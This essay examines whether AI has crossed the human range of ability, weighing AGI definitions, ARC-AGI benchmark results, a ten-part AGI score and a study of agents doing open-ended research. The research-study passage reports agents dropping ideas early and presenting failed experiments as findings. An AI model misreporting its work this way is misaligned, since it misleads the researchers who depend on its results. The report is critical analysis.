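A defender of claim C can accept every date given so far and still deny that AI has taken years to cross the human range. They could argue that the crossing starts only when an AI has the general ability that Yudkowsky's diagram was about, and that no language model has it yet.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, challenged Yudkowsky's use of "village idiot" in the 2025 LessWrong thread. He wrote that it is dumb to use "intelligence" to mean only doing well on tests that people like to use as benchmarks. He wanted to know whether AI gets its abilities from "generators", or underlying processes, similar to the ones that let humans reshape the world. He asked anyone who put the systems of 2025 at roughly the village idiot's level in that sense for their evidence.

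His standard is close to the one in Yudkowsky's 2008 reply to Anna Salamon, in which Yudkowsky also referred to a generator. But Yudkowsky's 2025 concession was about how AI appears from outside.

Thane Ruthenis similarly argued that if language models work by algorithms quite unlike those in human brains, we can infer little from their years at a roughly human level about how fast a true artificial general intelligence (AGI) would cross the human range. AGI has no agreed definition, but people generally use the term for an AI with abilities as broad as humans'.

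### Where the clock could start

People in these debates have proposed several abilities that might mark the point at which AI begins to cross the human range. An AI might need to learn unfamiliar tasks about as efficiently as people do, pursue a goal reliably for weeks, or do original research. Benson-Tilsen's standard is that the AI has whatever gave humans their power over the world.

The status of claim C depends on where the required ability lies in the human range. Nearly every adult can learn a simple new game and remember last week's instructions. An AI that can't do these things is arguably still below the village idiot, whatever it scores in mathematics, and claim C remains untested. Most people, however, can't do original research. If timing starts only when AI can do good research, AI will already have passed most of the human range. Claim C would then be about how fast AI leaves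 the range, as in MIRI's recent texts, rather than how fast AI crosses it.

Benson-Tilsen's standard is the hardest to test, because it is about how a system works inside. For example, people with brains like ours lived for many thousands of years with stone tools and little visible power over nature, so an observer at the time could easily have missed whatever made later civilisation possible. A participant in another LessWrong discussion objected that the internals are irrelevant to anyone worried about human extinction, since an AI could cause it without being "real" AGI. That is a good reason to watch what AI can do, but it doesn't tell us when to start measuring time for claim C.

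### The argument that AI qualified years ago

A LessWrong essay from the end of 2025 argues that, by the standards of 2010, AI became AGI in about 2021. As the writer remembers them, those standards would have been met by a program that could play chess and also talk about the game. They required the ability to reason about a wide range of subjects, which language models had.

The essay also calls the models of 2025 weakly superhuman. They scored above 100 on every IQ test in one comparison and could solve about half the problems in the Putnam competition, where the median student often gets zero or one point out of 120. The writer thinks people avoid admitting this by redefining the terms whenever AI satisfies them, just as earlier generations stopped calling proof checkers AI once they worked.

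One commenter who checked older definitions of AGI found that a 2007 book on the subject described the term as not fully defined. The clearest standard came from the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson, who wrote in 2005 that human-level AI would mean automating most of the tasks people do for pay. He wanted systems that could learn any of the thousands of jobs people do. Language models had not met that standard in 2025. A software developer in the same discussion estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 could do about half of a developer's job and was useless at the other half.

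Nilsson's standard is older than any language model, so it was not raised in response to their progress. But it is a strange point from which to time AI's crossing of the human range, because no single person can do most paid jobs. Even a brilliant person could learn only some of them in a lifetime. An AI could fall well short of Nilsson's standard and still be more broadly capable than any individual.

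The essay also claims that AI already improves itself, because Anthropic has trained Claude on Claude's own criticism of its answers since 2022. Commenters replied that people still design and supervise that process. One added that the model gets better at answering without getting better at improving AI, so the loop isn't recursive.

### Learning an unfamiliar game

The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. It has built three tests of this. In the first, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Language models did badly on this test until reasoning models arrived. When OpenAI's o3 did well, *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence*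 (2025) argued that o3 was not AGI and proposed a different benchmark. The essay on goalposts complains about this kind of response.

The second test has the same format but harder puzzles, which take people about five minutes each instead of thirty seconds. According to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the best models scored 3% in May 2025, and the Foundation treats anything below 5% as noise. The Foundation dropped any test puzzle that fewer than two human participants had solved, so the claim that humans can solve all the remaining puzzles is about people as a group.

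Scores on both tests later became harder to trust. The Foundation's paper on its third test, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think was given grids of numbers and called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning. The ARC puzzles use those colours, but the prompt didn't mention them. The Foundation concludes that the model had trained on a lot of ARC data, whether or not Google intended it to.

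ARC-AGI-3 replaces the puzzles with small video games that come with no instructions. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid, has a few keys and sometimes a pointer, and must discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Each game has at least six levels, and later levels combine lessons from earlier ones. The score depends on how many actions a player needs, so trying everything at random scores poorly. For comparison, the Foundation tested about 500 members of the public and took the median number of actions among those who finished each level.

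In March 2026 every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives 0.43% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported scores of 62.7% and 99.9% for GPT-6 Astra.

The two scores come from different harnesses, the programs that show a model the game and pass on its moves. In the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that even with reasoning effort set to none, Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. OpenAI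 had already reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that preserving reasoning and condensing conversations made a large difference to GPT-5.6 Sol.

TNW also warns against comparing Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, as many news reports did, because Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% in that harness, which is still about eight times Sol's score.

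Astra's score in the Standard harness is better for comparing companies, but the adapter seems closer to how people play. In the Standard harness, the model is rather like a person who forgets everything between moves except what is in a notebook. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness, which Astra did not fully manage.

In the adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Before launch, ARC Prize had expected that AI would keep needing more actions than people even when it could finish the games, and it acknowledges that this did not hold for Astra. It still writes, "we are not claiming that it is AGI", because the games have fixed rules and closed goals, unlike the real world. It had also said at launch that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

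This is a fast result for claim C. Within six months, AI went from almost complete failure to beating the typical person at learning games it had not seen before, though the change of harness explains part of the gain. Nobody has compared Astra with the best human players, so it is unknown whether AI has reached the top of the human range. The result also counts only actions, and leaves out both money and what Astra learned in pretraining. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, while participants earned roughly $13 per game attempted.

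### Remembering and carrying on

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) attempts to measure general ability more broadly. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". An AI can score up to 10 points on each of ten broad abilities, taken from a standard theory of human intelligence, and its total is the sum of those scores.

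| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

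The score of zero for storing long-term memories matters most here. GPT-5's weights stayed fixed after training, so it could not keep learning from its work as an employee does. Developers get around this by letting a model read very long records of earlier work. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "contortions" and doubt that this one will be enough for tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. Astra's results in the adapter show how well a workaround can do, but only over a short period, because people finish most of those games in a few minutes.

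*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the points because strength in one ability can then hide the complete absence of another. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, asks whether a system that retains nothing between sessions can be generally intelligent. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They write that an AI with 90 points and no lasting memory would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

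Multiplying the ten scores and taking the tenth root instead gives both models zero, because each has at least one score of zero. That formula would hide all the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5, so it isn't clearly better than adding. For claim C, the separate scores are more useful than any total. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics, but it had not reached the village idiot's level at remembering things like a new colleague's name, which even a dull adult can do.

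Ruthenis put more weight on agency. In *A Bear Case*, a set of predictions about AI progress, he argued that real agency means keeping to a goal through long chains of reasoning, even when the task has grown far beyond anything memorised. He thought language models were still as bad at this as GPT-3.5 had been. He wrote that programming agents broke down in complex projects and game-playing agents got stuck in loops. Those examples are much less convincing now, given Astra's games and the growth in time horizons from minutes to at least 16 hours, though 16 hours is still short compared with most jobs.

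Another participant in the 2025 thread asked whether AI could yet work alone as well as the worst professionals. The participant thought it could in therapy and tutoring but not in many other professions, even where it did most individual tasks better. If so, the participant wrote, the forecast about the village idiot and Einstein might not technically be falsified, though its spirit might be.

In 2026, AI still seemed to have some gaps at much simpler tasks. A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum considered whether an AI could organise a child's birthday party for about twenty guests, including the invitations, replies, food and cake, within a budget. The writer thought this should be very easy by then, but knew of no documented case. AI agents may well have done it without anyone writing it up, so the lack of an example is weak evidence that they can't. But most adults can organise such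 a party, so it tests the bottom of the human range better than an Olympiad problem does.

### Original research

Research is the ability that matters most for recursive self-improvement, and the most careful test of it so far is small. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) used the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was how language models take on personas and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model built for tables no longer resembles its training data.

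An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with $3,000 of model use, further credit for experiments and full access to the web. It could not find the answers online because the original papers were not public. Their authors then graded the agent's own papers, acting as conference reviewers.

The agents did all the engineering without help. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Of the eleven collaborators of the researchers who had predicted beforehand whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, nine expected that they would. But the authors rejected both papers, giving one a score of 2 out of 6 and the other a 1.

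The agents' main weakness was judgement. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both tested reasonable ideas on small or artificial datasets, dropped them too early, and presented the failures as findings. Viet Nguyen, one of the reviewers, called it a "huge leap" to conclude from a few unsuccessful signals that no useful signal existed. The agents' AI reviewers raised many of the same objections, but the agents added caveats to their claims instead of starting again. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems.

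Two papers are too few to estimate a success rate. The reviewers knew that an AI had written them, and may have favoured their own methods after spending months on the same questions. The agents had far less time than the authors, although they used less than half of their model budget. Correcting for all of this would probably not raise such low scores enough for the papers to be accepted.

The companies' own figures are more favourable. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that does well-defined research tasks which would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still direct the work and set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed human intervention. Anthropic said that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under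 1% six months earlier, but people supervise that work, and the figure is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

These claims are compatible with the two rejections, because a company could automate a large share of its work with systems that still choose badly when nobody tells them what to try. Much of a laboratory's research consists of well-defined tasks, and Kirgis and colleagues admit that they don't know how much depends on open-ended questions.

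The rejections are also little evidence of how Opus 4.8 compares with the bottom of the human range, because most people could neither write a paper that NeurIPS would accept nor do the engineering behind one. Opus 4.8 had worse judgement than good researchers but was far better at engineering than most people, which puts it somewhere inside the human range.

### The verdict for each starting date

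The table gives a verdict on claim C for each starting date, based on the time from that date to December 2026. The strict version of the claim allows about a month, following Yudkowsky's illustration, and a looser version would allow a few years.

| When AI reached the relevant ability | Basis for the date | Time since then | Verdict on claim C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 or 2021 | Early language models could discuss almost anything | 5 to 6½ years | False |
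| 2023 | GPT-4's general competence in conversation | Over 3½ years | Strict version false, looser version doubtful |
| 2024 | Yudkowsky's own dating, GPT-4o or o1 | 2 to 2½ years | Strict version false, looser version still open |
| September 2026 | Astra's efficiency at learning new games | About 3 months | Strict version doubtful, looser version untested |
| Not yet | The views of Benson-Tilsen and Ruthenis | None | Untested |

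The verdicts for 2023 and 2024 don't depend on whether AI has now reached Einstein's level. If OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof counts as reaching that level, the crossing took about three and a half years from GPT-4, or roughly two from GPT-4o or o1, which is far longer than a month in either case.

The time AI takes to cross the human range has to be measured on a single ability, so the row for September 2026 needs more care. ARC Prize published Astra's scores on 3 September, and OpenAI released its Navier–Stokes proof on 8 September. The five days between them are not a crossing time, because the two results involve different abilities and AI had been improving at mathematics for years.

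Defenders of claim C can keep the forecast about speed by answering "not yet", but they must then accept that AI can write, program, persuade and prove theorems without the general ability that the forecast was about. Few people on either side expected that in 2008. They must also accept that claim C implies nothing about the systems that people have been using since GPT-3.

### What would count against "not yet"

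It is reasonable to claim that AI has not yet reached the relevant general capability, as long as something could show the claim to be wrong. Defenders of the claim might decide after each new AI achievement that the achievement didn't require general ability. To avoid this, they would have to name in advance a test that an ordinary person can pass. If only good scientists could pass the test, we would start timing AI's crossing of the human range only once AI was already near the top.

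Defenders could also lose confidence gradually. Suppose a defender is 80% sure that a system lacks general ability, and expects a system with that ability to pass a certain test 90% of the time and a system without it to pass 30% of the time. If the system passes, the defender's confidence should fall to 57%. If it also passes a second, independent test of the same kind, that confidence should fall to 31%. A defender who is still 80% sure after both results is no longer treating the tests as evidence.

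Some public tests exist, but none settles whether the capability has been reached. ARC Prize said in advance what would count as beating ARC-AGI-3, but also that beating it would not prove AGI. The ten-part score of Hendrycks and colleagues has signatories who disagree about a great deal, including Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of claims made for language models. They would find it hard to dismiss a score of 100, but they did not propose it as a test of Yudkowsky's forecast. Paul Christiano's doublings of world output test takeoff, rather than whether the capability has been reached. No defender of claim C seems to have accepted in advance any result as the point from which to start counting time.

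An ordinary remote job would make a fair test. A dull adult can learn simple office work in a few weeks, remember corrections and keep the job for months without constant help. This requires lasting memory, reliability and some learning, but no original research. If an AI could do this in several offices, it would be hard to argue that it was still below the village idiot. Claim C would then predict that AI would match the best people at such work within about a month. If it still couldn't after three years, the claim would have failed on its defenders' own terms.
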